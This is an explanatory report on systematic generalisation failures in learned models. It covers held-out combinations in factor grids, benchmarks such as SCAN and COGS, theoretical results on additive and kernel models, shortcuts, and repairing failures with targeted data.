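# Finding and repairing systematic generalisation failures in learned models with targeted data

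## What does it mean for a model to generalise systematically?

Systematic generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of things that one already handles separately. For example, a person who knows red things and knows triangles will recognise a red triangle at first sight. A learned model, which is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules a programmer wrote, may fail to do so. It can label red squares and blue triangles almost perfectly, go wrong on nearly every red triangle, and still have a good average score. Work on such failures involves finding the combinations on which a model fails and repairing the failures with targeted data, meaning training examples collected or generated in response to them.

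Most of the models in this report are neural networks, which consist of large numbers of simple units connected by weighted links. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives appropriate outputs for the examples it receives. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes this basic recipe as unchanged since the field began. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a further, usually much smaller set of examples, and is a common way to apply a repair. Distribution shift is any difference between the mix of inputs in the training data and the mix the model receives in use. For example, there is a distribution shift if red triangles make up none of the training data but a tenth of the inputs in use.

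### The factor grid

Suppose a model has to name the colour and the shape of the object in a picture. Colour and shape are factors, properties along which the inputs vary. With four values each they give sixteen combinations:

| | triangle | square | circle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | held out | seen | seen | seen |
| blue | seen | held out | seen | seen |
| green | seen | seen | held out | seen |
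| yellow | seen | seen | seen | held out |

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) uses grids of this kind. It writes the space of combinations as a Cartesian product, C = C₁ × C₂, where C₁ is the set of colours and C₂ the set of shapes. The training support T is the subset of C that occurs in the training data, here twelve cells out of sixteen. The four remaining cells are held-out combinations, which are absent from training although each of their parts occurs there. The parts must occur in training for the test to measure recombination. If no triangle of any colour had appeared, failure on red triangles would only show that the model had not learned triangles.

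One cell can hold thousands of pictures, because objects also differ in position, rotation and background. A new picture from a cell seen in training is a much easier test than any picture from an empty cell. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* counts pictures from seen cells as in-distribution and pictures from empty cells as out-of-distribution. Researchers choose which factors define the grid. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) includes only factors that bear on the task, so a small blue cube is a new combination if training had no small blue cubes, whatever the colour of the floor and the wall behind it.

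Real input spaces have far more than sixteen cells, and training sets normally leave some of them empty. Ten factors with four values each give 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. In LAION-400M, a web-scale collection of captioned images, Uselis and his co-authors found that most noun-adjective pairs were missing. "Melted apple" and "tiny seat" are among the pairs that occur rarely or never.

The systematicity gap is the drop in accuracy from seen combinations to held-out ones. If a model labels 96% of new pictures correctly in the twelve seen cells and 60% in the four held-out cells, the gap is 36 points. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) measures systematicity in a similar way, by whether accuracy falls from a base set to recombinations of its parts.

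In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence word by word, to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The commands came from SCAN, a small artificial language with 20,910 of them. When a random fifth of the commands were held out for testing, their best overall design got 99.7% right. When training included "jump" only as a bare command, but included "run twice", "walk twice" and every other composed command for the other verbs, the same design got only 0.08% of the composed "jump" commands right. When "turn left" was instead the command that appeared only on its own, the design got 90.0% of the composed "turn left" commands right. The gap therefore depends on both the model and which combinations are held out, so a single figure for a network's systematicity can mislead.

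Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, therefore set a stricter standard. They first specify which training supports count as fair. A classifier trained on any of these supports must then label every cell correctly and predict the same probabilities as it would if trained on any other. They concede that requiring identical probabilities is an idealisation.

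For large language models the grid is harder to draw, because usually only the developer knows the training support. *CompoST* (2025), a benchmark of questions put to language models, notes that developers often do not publish their training data, and that even published data is too big to search for anything beyond exact strings. It therefore defines systematicity without mentioning training: a model is systematic if, when it understands some complex expressions, it also understands the others that can be built from their parts. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) objects to definitions of this sort, arguing that nobody can judge whether a model recombines parts without knowing the contexts in which they appeared in training. This objection matters more for successes than for failures, because a correct answer may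 be recall, whereas a model that handles the parts but not the whole has failed to combine them, whatever its training data contained.

### Two senses of "systematic"

This literature also uses "systematic" in a second, nearly opposite sense. A model generalises systematically when it applies the same rule to new combinations as to familiar ones. Its failures are systematic when they recur across a region of the input space that somebody can describe. For example, it might label every yellow star a yellow circle but handle the other fifteen cells of the grid well. Errors spread evenly over the whole grid, such as one wrong picture in twenty, are scattered rather than systematic.

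Models that don't generalise systematically often fail systematically too, but either problem can occur without the other. A network with no general rule for joining colour to shape is likely to get many examples wrong when a colour and shape never appeared together in training. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a study of how to test networks for systematic generalisation, cites work by Dessì and Baroni on convolutional networks, which process a sequence through sliding filters. These networks recombined SCAN commands better than recurrent networks did, but their remaining errors followed no pattern. A model can also fail systematically inside its training support, for instance on green stars when the training data contains few of them or labels them wrongly. Consistently applying a rule can cause such failures too. A network that identifies shapes by their complete outline will mislabel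 every star that runs off the edge of the picture.

The second sense matters first for repair, because one can only collect examples of a region one can describe. How finely to describe it is a matter of judgement. *CB-SLICE* (2026) presents a method for finding error slices, where a slice is a subset of the data that shares some property. The method prioritises slices whose members fail for the same reason over slices that include every failing example of a broad kind. For example, the slice "men with blonde hair" might include one problem with young men and another with rosy-cheeked men, and the two might need different data.

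### Why the average hides the failure

Overall error is a weighted average of the errors in the slices:

total error = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

where w is a slice's share of the test set and e its error rate. A slice that makes up 1% of the test set and has an error rate of 80% adds 0.01 × 80 = 0.8 percentage points.

Suppose a model is tested on 10,000 pictures, 100 of them green stars, and gets 80% of the green stars and 4% of the other pictures wrong. It makes 80 + 396 = 476 errors, so its accuracy is 95.24%. If it had handled green stars as well as the rest, its accuracy would have been 96%. The overall accuracy doesn't show that green stars account for the difference. With only 1,000 test pictures and the same proportion of green stars, the difference would be about as large as the ordinary sampling error, roughly 0.7 points, and there would be only ten green stars to examine.

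Total error is an even poorer measure of performance on held-out combinations. The test set is usually a random sample from the same source as the training data, so a combination that is absent from training will be absent or nearly absent from the test set too. It then adds little or nothing to total error, even if the model gets every picture of that combination wrong.

A model's overall accuracy can hide much lower accuracy on a subgroup. *CIFA* (2026), a paper on face analysis, reports that a standard image network had an overall accuracy of 92.34% on one collection of face photographs but 65.91% on the worst subgroup. On another collection, the same kind of network reached 98.94% overall and 91.43% on the worst subgroup, so the gap varies a good deal. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compared ordinary patient groups with groups found by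 slice discovery, an automatic search for coherent slices of the data on which a model does badly. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across the ordinary groups and from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered ones. Part of the wider spread may come from differences in how common the disease was, which ranged from 8% to 61% across the discovered groups.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this pattern hidden stratification and gives the example of a scan reader with high overall accuracy that consistently misses a rare but aggressive cancer. Averages of quantities other than accuracy can conceal even more. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that a simulated sample can match a population's mean and still be wrong about every subgroup if the errors cancel. Error rates cannot cancel, but averaging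 a high rate in one group with low rates in others often hides it. The paper recommends reporting the result for the worst group next to the average, and including groups formed by crossing two or three attributes, which means checking the grid's cells as well as its rows and columns.

### What the usual tests vary

Researchers test several kinds of generalisation under the same general heading, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

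- New combinations of familiar parts. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" should understand "brown cat". This is the case that the grid depicts. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, built a visual version with 36 letters and digits and four spatial relations, which yields 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions of the form "is there an A left of a B?". In the sparsest version training covers 144 of them and the test covers the rest.
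- Longer inputs or outputs than any in training. Lake and Baroni trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on commands that need 24 to 48. Their best network got 20.8% right.
- Substitution of synonyms. Replacing a word with another of the same meaning should leave the answer unchanged.
- New structures. *COGS* (2020), a test in which models translate sentences into logical form, separates lexical generalisation (a familiar word in a familiar structure where it has not stood before) from structural generalisation, where the structure of the sentence is itself new. Only three of its 21 categories are structural. A later benchmark, SLOG, adds 17 more, and according to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) its training data contains no relative clauses and no wh-questions at all.

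*Compositionality decomposed* adds two tests. One checks whether a model works out the smaller parts of an expression before the larger ones, and the other measures how readily it prefers a rule to an exception. Strictly speaking, longer inputs fall outside the grid above, because they need a value of a factor that never occurs in training. They would add a fifth column to the grid rather than fill an empty cell, and we should expect them to be harder.

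Vegner and colleagues sort tests of new combinations by three increasingly demanding levels of systematicity, which the philosopher Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. Weak systematicity covers new sentences in which every word appears in a position it occupied in training. For example, a model trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" should handle "Mary loves John". Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with embedded clauses. Strong systematicity requires a model to handle words in positions they never occupied in training. Vegner and colleagues suspect that the random split of SCAN tests only weak systematicity, which would make the 99.7% result less impressive than it looks.

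### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The idea of systematicity comes from an argument about human minds. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", and in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why. This would not be true of someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book. That person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because one can learn any entry in a phrase book without the others.

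Any real speaker who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and the obvious explanation is that sentences have parts. If "John" and "Mary" are both noun phrases and "saw" is a verb that takes one on either side, then the same knowledge lets a speaker understand both sentences. Vocabulary doesn't work this way, since knowing "cat" doesn't help a speaker understand "deciduous conifer". Fodor and Pylyshyn then extended the argument from language to thought. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John, so the mental representations of the two thoughts must also share parts, and the mind must operate on those parts. Neural networks, which they called connectionist models, are not guaranteed to work this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a neural network at the level of thought, though a network might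 implement the symbol system that is. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, presents the challenge as a dilemma. A connectionist theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a symbol system is not an alternative to symbol systems.

This argument is about what an architecture produces by default, not what it permits, so it does not claim that networks cannot behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas show the difference with a tiny language that has two names, a and b, one relation, R, and four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind that stored the four sentences as a list would understand all of them and behave perfectly systematically. But nothing about a list explains why it is complete. If bRa were removed, the other three entries would work as before. A system that builds sentences from a, b and R produces all four by default,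 and would need an added restriction to exclude one. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that such restrictions are possible.

Vegner and colleagues make the same distinction between behavioural and representational systematicity, and they stress that the first can be weak evidence for the second. Psychologists once took an animal's success at matching pairs of "same" and "different" items as proof that it grasped the relation, until experiments showed that some animals were responding to the amount of variety in the display. Behavioural failure is also ambiguous, because a network may represent the parts properly and lose them in a later stage of processing.

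Researchers disagree about how far current networks have closed the gap with humans. Griffiths and colleagues argue that large language models combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, and that people are themselves imperfect at rule-like recombination. They think a gap remains but is smaller than ever before. Goodale and Mascarenhas hold that generic networks neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. They also reject the claim that meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it learns new ones quickly, has met the challenge of systematicity. Neither case is conclusive about the largest models, because Griffiths and colleagues rely partly on anecdote, and Goodale and Mascarenhas's new experiments use small networks trained on artificial languages.

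How a model represents colour and shape can affect how far a repair spreads. If the model works like a list with sixteen entries, new pictures of red triangles will correct one entry and leave blue squares as they were. If it represents colour and shape separately, the same pictures might also improve the other held-out cells. Accuracy on red triangles can't distinguish the two cases because it would improve in both, but accuracy on the held-out cells that received no new pictures can give some evidence.

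## Why do models fail on particular combinations?

A network can get every training example right whether it stores the grid as a list or represents colours and shapes separately. Training directly constrains only its answers in the seen cells. Suppose a model has learned the twelve seen cells of the four-by-four grid perfectly, and gives each of the four held-out cells one of the sixteen possible colour-and-shape labels. There are 16⁴ = 65,536 ways to label those four cells, and all of them fit the training data equally well, but only one is right. Which labelling the network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever in its architecture, starting weights and training procedure favours some functions that fit the data over others.

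Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026), in *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, measured how much a learner has to assume on the sentence-translation test COGS. They checked whether each held-out sentence follows from the training sentences when certain grammatical positions or words are treated as interchangeable, which required no model training. With no such assumption, 26% of the held-out sentences follow. The figure rises to 69% if the learner ignores where in the sentence a phrase is embedded and merges the roles of agent, recipient and thing acted upon. It reaches 96% if words of the same class also count as interchangeable. A learner needs this last assumption to handle words that appear only on their own in training, as "jump" did for Lake and Baroni's networks.

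A learner can also assume too much. Treating "in", "on" and "beside" phrases alike, along with other broad groups of positions, raises coverage of deeply nested modifiers from 22% to 98.5%, but reduces the sentence patterns in the training data to two. A learner with that bias would probably accept many sentences it should reject. Maeda and his co-authors chose these assumptions by hand, so their figures show which biases would be enough but don't establish which ones a network has.

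### The additive case

Some assumptions are strong enough to settle every held-out cell. The easiest to work through is additivity:

f(colour, shape) = u(colour) + v(shape)

For example, the price of a tile might be an amount for its colour plus an amount for its shape. Suppose the training data contains no red triangles but gives the prices of red circles, blue circles and blue triangles. Then

f(red, triangle) = f(red, circle) − f(blue, circle) + f(blue, triangle)

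because the amounts for blue and for circle cancel. The learner doesn't need to know the separate amounts for red and triangle, and couldn't find them out anyway. Adding 1 to every colour amount and subtracting 1 from every shape amount leaves all the prices unchanged.

A graph shows which unseen cells can be calculated this way. It has the four colours on the left, the four shapes on the right, and a line between a colour and a shape for every seen cell. The calculation above follows the path from red to circle to blue to triangle, alternately adding and subtracting the prices along it. The same method works for any other path, so the seen cells determine an unseen one whenever a path joins its colour to its shape.

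If no path of seen combinations links an unseen combination's colour to its shape, the seen prices do not determine its price. Suppose we take the group of all colours and shapes that can be reached from that colour, then add 5 to the group's colour amounts and subtract 5 from its shape amounts. Every seen price stays the same, because a seen combination has either both its parts in the group or neither. The unseen price rises by 5, because its colour is in the group and its shape is not.

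It takes at least seven lines to connect eight points, so seven cells is the minimum. The four red cells and the other three triangles will do, and the remaining nine prices follow from them. Eight badly placed cells are not enough. Suppose red and blue occur only as triangles and squares, while green and yellow occur only as circles and stars:

| | triangle | square | circle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
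| red | 11 | 21 | 31 or 26 | 41 or 36 |
| blue | 12 | 22 | 32 or 27 | 42 or 37 |
| green | 13 or 18 | 23 or 28 | 33 | 43 |
| yellow | 14 or 19 | 24 or 29 | 34 | 44 |

The cells with a single price are the ones seen in training. The left-hand prices come from colour amounts of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and shape amounts of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The right-hand prices add 5 to the green and yellow amounts and subtract 5 from the circle and star amounts. Both sets of amounts fit the training data exactly, but they disagree on all eight unseen cells. More examples from the two blocks would not resolve this, but a single red circle would connect the blocks and determine the prices in all eight.

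Uselis and colleagues (2026) give the number of well-placed combinations needed as 1 + k(n − 1) for k factors with n values each. That is seven combinations for two factors of four values, and 31 out of about a million for ten such factors, so additivity greatly reduces the data needed if it holds.

In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) apply the same arithmetic to photographs. In their running example, the training set has landbirds on land, landbirds on water and waterbirds on water, and the test set adds waterbirds on land. The missing group equals waterbirds on water, minus landbirds on water, plus landbirds on land. They define the discrete affine hull of a training set as all the combinations that can be reached by weighted sums of this kind, with weights that add up to one. For two factors this is the same as the path rule, but the definition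 also covers three or more.

Mahajan and his co-authors assume that the logarithm of a picture's probability given its attributes is a sum of one term per attribute, plus a constant for each combination. They prove that, under this assumption, a learner can extrapolate to every combination in the hull and to none outside it. An ordinary classifier of bird-and-background pairs does not extrapolate this way by itself, because it learns to assign zero probability to pairs that never occurred in training. Their method therefore trains a classifier with an additive form and then corrects it for how often each combination is expected at test time.

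### Two combinations per value

Image networks usually turn a picture into a feature vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a simple final layer computes the label from it. Features are linearly factored if the vector for a red triangle is the sum of a vector for red and a vector for triangle. Uselis and colleagues proved in 2025 that with such features, two combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that labels every unseen combination correctly. On the four-by-four grid, that means training on eight of the 16 cells.

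The two-block grid also has two combinations per value, but it leaves eight cells open. The proof does not cover this grid because it uses a particular layout, in which each colour occurs with one shape and the next, wrapping round at the end. Red occurs as triangle and square, blue as square and circle, green as circle and star, and yellow as star and triangle. The lines between colours and shapes then form a single loop through all eight points. The theorem holds for this loop, but having two combinations per value is not sufficient in general.

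The proof averages the feature vectors in each seen cell and solves the resulting equations for the colour and shape vectors. The last equation round the loop follows from the other seven, although Uselis and his co-authors describe the equations as fully independent. The proof still holds because they measure every vector relative to the overall mean, so the colour vectors must sum to zero, and so must the shape vectors. This removes the one remaining degree of freedom. In the two-block layout the same requirement is too weak, because one can shift the colour vectors of one block up and those of the other down without changing the sum.

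A classifier can fit all the training pictures and still get new combinations wrong. In the two-block data, every circle is green or yellow, so the classifier can count roundness as evidence for green without making any training errors. It may then label a red circle "green".

The theorem also requires the same number of pictures in each cell, and colour and shape vectors that are as independent as possible. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that this independence can break down when a factor has many values. Linear factorisation is also only partly true of real networks. In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues found that sums of per-factor vectors explained roughly 40% to 60% of the relevant variation in the features of pretrained image networks, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline.

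That shortfall matters because of another result in the same paper, which covers factors with two values each and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps) on top of a fixed network. In this setting, only linearly factored features can meet the paper's strict standard of correct and identical predictions from every fair training support. The directions for different factors must also be at right angles, so that a change of colour doesn't look like a change of shape.

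### What kernel models can extend

So far additivity has been a property of the task or of the features. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, show that it can also come from the learner. They study kernel models, which predict the answer for a new input x by adding up contributions from the training examples according to their similarity to x:

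f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

Here K measures similarity and training sets the weights a. Neural networks that are very wide or start with large weights behave approximately like kernel models, which are much easier to analyse. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that similarity depends only on how many parts two inputs share, so a red circle is exactly as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

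They prove that the prediction of such a model is always a sum of values for the single parts and for those groups of parts that occurred together in training. With two factors, this gives

seen cell: f = f₁(colour) + f₂(shape) + f₁₂(colour, shape)

unseen cell: f = f₁(colour) + f₂(shape)

The third term lets the model fit any training data. Pairs that never occurred in training have no such term, so the model's predictions for them are additive even when the true rule is not.

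Additivity rules out some simple tasks. Suppose that six items belong to two hidden classes, A, B and C in one and D, E and F in the other, and the model has to judge whether two items belong together. A person who knows that A goes with B and B with C can infer that A goes with C, but an additive model cannot do this in general. Suppose it must give matching pairs positive scores and all other pairs negative scores. Then the scores for A with B and D with E must be positive, while those for A with E and D with B must be negative. This is impossible, because additivity makes the first two scores add up to the same total as the last two. An additive model can, however, put items in order, by giving each item a rank and subtracting one rank from the other.

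Even on additive tasks, these models can go wrong. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, the model learns to add two numbers between −4 and 4 from all the pairs that contain a zero. This training set is a complete row and a complete column, so it determines every other sum. The model fits it perfectly and then underestimates the rest, because it has stored part of each training answer in the term for the whole pair, and that part is missing for new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. The predicted sum is the true sum multiplied by

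m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where p is the number of values whose complete row and column are in the training data, and S is the share of the model's representation that encodes each single part. S is ½ if the model doesn't represent whole pairs at all, and then m = 1. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.67, so the model's answer to 3 + 3 is 4. With p = 3, m rises to 0.86 and the answer to about 5.1.

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary deep networks on images containing two pictures, each representing a number. The predictions for new pairs were again too close to zero, and they improved as the training set covered more rows and columns. Moving the two pictures further apart also helped, though only slightly in vision transformers. The theory correctly predicts the direction of these effects but does not bound their size in deep networks. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language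 models, and they note that other ways of learning could avoid the limits of kernel models.

### Knowing how the parts combine

The rule for combining parts need not be addition. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) consider pictures of two sprites (small shapes), one of which may partly cover the other. They prove that a model generalises to all combinations if its training data meets two conditions and the model already has the correct rule for combining parts.

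- Compositional support: every value of each part that occurs in testing also occurs somewhere in training.
- Sufficient support: each part occurs in enough different company for the learner to work out what it contributes. If the front sprite always covers the same corner of the back one, for instance, nobody can learn what that corner looks like.

The proof also assumes that the model matches the training data perfectly, that the functions are smooth, and that the starting point is known. The method is to find how the picture changes as each part changes, then add up the changes. This suits factors that vary continuously, such as position and size, but is less helpful for categories such as colour and shape, which have no values in between. The two-block grid has compositional support, since every colour and every shape occurs, but the data still do not determine the offset between the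 blocks.

Their main experiment shows how much the learner matters. They trained networks to draw a picture of two sprites from a description. During training, one sprite stayed at one or two fixed settings while the other varied. A single all-purpose network scored an R² of 0.948 on new pictures of the kinds seen in training, but −0.500 over all combinations (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always drawing the average picture). A model that drew each sprite separately and had the overlay rule built in scored 0.957 and 0.951 on the same two tests. The all-purpose network had the capacity for the task, because it reached 0.931 over all combinations when its training examples came from all of them.

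Breaking the conditions usually increased errors. When the training data left out a range of positions, the errors appeared in exactly that range. When the sprites were always so close together that part of the back one stayed hidden, R² over all combinations fell to 0.589. However, a version with transparent sprites broke the second condition and still scored 0.979, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

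Language models don't have the right combination rule built in. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. The functions included sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels and returning the most frequent letter. Models trained only on the final outputs appeared to handle new sequences well, but different sequences often compute the same thing. For example, if the most frequent letter in a string is a vowel, removing the consonants before or after finding it gives the same answer. When Pruthi and her co-authors made sure that no test sequence had such an equivalent in training, accuracy dropped to nearly zero. A cell can therefore look empty even though the training data already contains an equivalent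 sequence.

### Shortcuts and rare combinations

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not across the whole input space. Suppose a model is trained to name the shape in a picture, and 9,500 of its 10,000 training pictures are red triangles, blue squares, green circles or yellow stars. The other 500 are spread evenly over the twelve remaining combinations of these colours and shapes, about 42 in each. A model that uses only colour, and so labels anything red "triangle", gets 95% of the training pictures right. It also gets about 95% on a random test set from the same source. On a test set with equal numbers of all sixteen combinations, its accuracy falls to 25%, with every error in the twelve rare combinations.

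Learning the shapes would raise training accuracy by only five points. A flexible network can also gain those five points by keeping the colour rule and memorising the 500 exceptions, so even perfect training accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found this pattern in a task with two contexts, where the first of two features decides the category in context 1 and the second decides it in context 2. They held out all the inputs whose first feature points to category 2 and whose second points to category 1. Answering with the context number was right for two thirds of the remaining data, but is always wrong on the held-out inputs. Kernel models got either all of the held-out inputs right or none of them, depending on how strongly they represented the context by itself. The ones that failed had used the context as a shortcut and memorised the exceptions. Deep networks scored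 below chance on the held-out inputs, as one would expect if they used a shortcut rather than guessed. When training included some of the missing feature pairs, the context became a much weaker predictor (9/16 in one version) and the networks scored above chance.

In the example of the 10,000 pictures, all sixteen cells contain data, so the problem differs from that of an empty cell. If the link between colour and shape were perfect, only four cells would be full. "Go by colour" and "go by shape" would then give the same answer on every training picture, and more data from those four cells could not distinguish them. At 95%, the 500 exceptions do distinguish the two rules, but they have little influence on the average error that training reduces. Only these exceptions connect the four common pairs, so any additive estimate for the whole grid depends on them. An average over the roughly 42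 pictures in a rare cell is about seven and a half times as noisy as one over the 2,375 in a common cell.

Frequency also affects transformers. Pruthi and colleagues varied how often each function appeared at each position in the sequence, and accuracy on new sequences fell steadily as training and test frequencies diverged, even when models were trained on intermediate results as well as final ones. Because all the test sequences were new, the experiment shows the effect of rare functions and positions, but not of whole combinations that appear only rarely in training.

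Mahajan and colleagues treat absent and rare combinations as separate problems. Reweighting existing data cannot help with a combination that has no pictures. Counting each of the 500 exceptions 57 times in training would give all sixteen combinations equal weight, but the 42 pictures of a rare combination might still show too few positions and backgrounds.

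## What do tests on held-out combinations show?

In a controlled split, researchers divide data into training and test sets and choose which combinations to exclude from training. This lets them change one property of the training data at a time, such as the number of examples or combinations, and measure how the systematicity gap changes.

Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, built splits of this kind for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Their pictures show blocks that vary in size, colour, material and shape. For one split, they held out rubber cylinders. They removed every picture containing one, and every question mentioning one because a model might learn about the combination from text alone. The remaining 560,000 training pairs of picture and question still included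 rubber cubes and metal cylinders.

They made four test sets for the split:

| | Only seen pairs | Rubber cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| One object, asking only whether it fits a description | simple, seen | simple, held out |
| Several objects, longer questions | complex, seen | complex, held out |

If the gap is small in the simple row and large in the complex row, the model can recognise rubber cylinders but makes mistakes when it also has to reason about a crowded scene. A large gap in both rows suggests that it can't recognise the cylinders reliably.

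The raw scores should also be compared with a baseline, because a model that always answered "no" would get 75% on the simple held-out test. With enough training data, more than 93% of the model-combination pairs beat that figure, and a few reached 100%. Berlot-Attwell and his co-authors built 29 such splits, covering every pair of the four factors. Accuracy varied by about 25 points between held-out combinations, so any single split could have been misleading.

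### SCAN

The best-known controlled splits come from SCAN, the artificial command language of Lake and Baroni. Each command has exactly one correct action sequence. "Jump opposite left and walk thrice", for example, means turn left twice, jump once and walk three times. Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs on each split:

| Split | Missing from training | Best design overall | Best design for this split |
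|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random fifth of the commands | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Length | commands that need more than 22 actions | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "turn left" inside longer commands | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "jump" inside longer commands | 0.08% | 1.2% |

On the random split, the network needs surprisingly little training data. With only 2% of the commands in training, the best design got about 54% of the rest right, and with 4% it got about 93%. But it mostly had to join shorter commands it had already seen. Even at 2%, every test command without an "and" or "after", whether it stood alone or formed half of a longer command, also appeared in training, on average eight times.

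The network gets much more practice with the action for "turn left" than with the action for "jump". The action for "turn left" also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left". The action for "jump" occurs in the answer to one command only, so the network had no basis for treating "jump" as the same kind of word as "run", "look" and "walk". Lake and Baroni found that the network's internal representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", while that of "jump" was far from all three.

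They then added a few composed "jump" commands to the training data and tested the network on the rest. Accuracy was 4.1% with four added commands, 15.3% with eight, 70.2% with sixteen and 89.9% with thirty-two. Thirty-two examples therefore fixed most of the failure, and most of the improvement came between eight and sixteen, though a person would probably need one example or none.

High accuracy on a split can also hide a systematic failure. In a typical run of the "turn left" experiment, the network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined another command to a plain "turn left" or to "turn left thrice". For example, it executed "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left".

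On the length split, the networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni told the best network how long each answer should be, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Even with that help, its accuracy fell from about 96% on answers of 24 actions to 23% on answers of 48.

A small translation experiment suggests that the problem isn't limited to SCAN. Lake and Baroni added the sentence "I am daxy", with an invented French equivalent, to an English-French training set 1,000 times. They then tested the network on eight simple variations, such as "you are not daxy", and it translated only one correctly. It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions in training.

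### COGS, CFQ and later results

*COGS* moved the test to English-like sentences and held out combinations of words and grammatical roles. For example, a noun might appear only as a subject in training and only as an object in the test. For most test types, the training data has just one sentence containing the word being tested. Raising that number to 100 significantly improved all three networks in the study on new uses of words, but not on new sentence structures.

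Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), which Keysers and colleagues published in 2020, tests whether models can translate questions into database queries. Its main splits keep the mix of basic elements similar in the training and test sets but change how those elements are combined. COGS was not designed to match the mix, so a failure there may partly reflect differences in word frequency between the two sets.

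Some failures on COGS occur even though the training data supports the right answer. Maeda and colleagues found that in the six test types where a verb changes its pattern (from active to passive, for instance), 88% to 90% of the held-out sentences follow from the training data with no added assumption. They note that a transformer's published accuracies are low on some types that the data supports.

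Pretraining, or training a model on a large general dataset before the task, improved the scores. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that even models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. Both tests are in English, so the gain can hardly come from having seen the test words in use. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse. Larger models benefited more clearly from pretraining, but without it they generalised worse than smaller ones.

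### Meta-learning for compositionality

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training instead of the network. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a standard transformer on a long series of episodes, each with its own small artificial language. One episode might show that "dax" means a red disc, "fep" a blue disc, and "dax blicket" three red discs, and then give "fep blicket" as the query. The network receives the study examples and the query as a single input and must produce three blue discs. Memorising what "blicket" means doesn't help, because the meanings change between episodes. At test time the weights stay fixed, and the network must infer the new language from the examples in its input.

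Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 study examples in such a language and then ten queries. The participants' answers matched the rules 80.7% of the time, and those of the network, which had also trained on typical human mistakes, 82.4% of the time. For answers longer than any in the study examples, the figures were 72.5% for people and 77.8% for the network. The network from the most systematic of ten training runs got every query right when it always gave its most probable answer.

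The method also reduced errors to below 1% on the SCAN and COGS tests that involve new words and new word combinations, including the "jump" split. Lake and Baroni left aside the tests of new sentence structures. They created the episodes for these benchmarks by shuffling the meanings of words of the same type. This teaches the network that such words are interchangeable, which is the assumption that Maeda and his co-authors found a learner needs for these cases. An ordinary transformer can therefore acquire the right inductive bias from data, provided someone knows which bias it needs and builds the data accordingly.

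In their 2026 reanalysis, Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic, which was trained only on rule-following answers. They kept the grammar and study examples from the original evaluation and generated 100 random query strings. They ran each string with every possible assignment of words to colours, which should not affect whether the network answers correctly. The network was always right on 51 strings, sometimes right on 24 and always wrong on 25.

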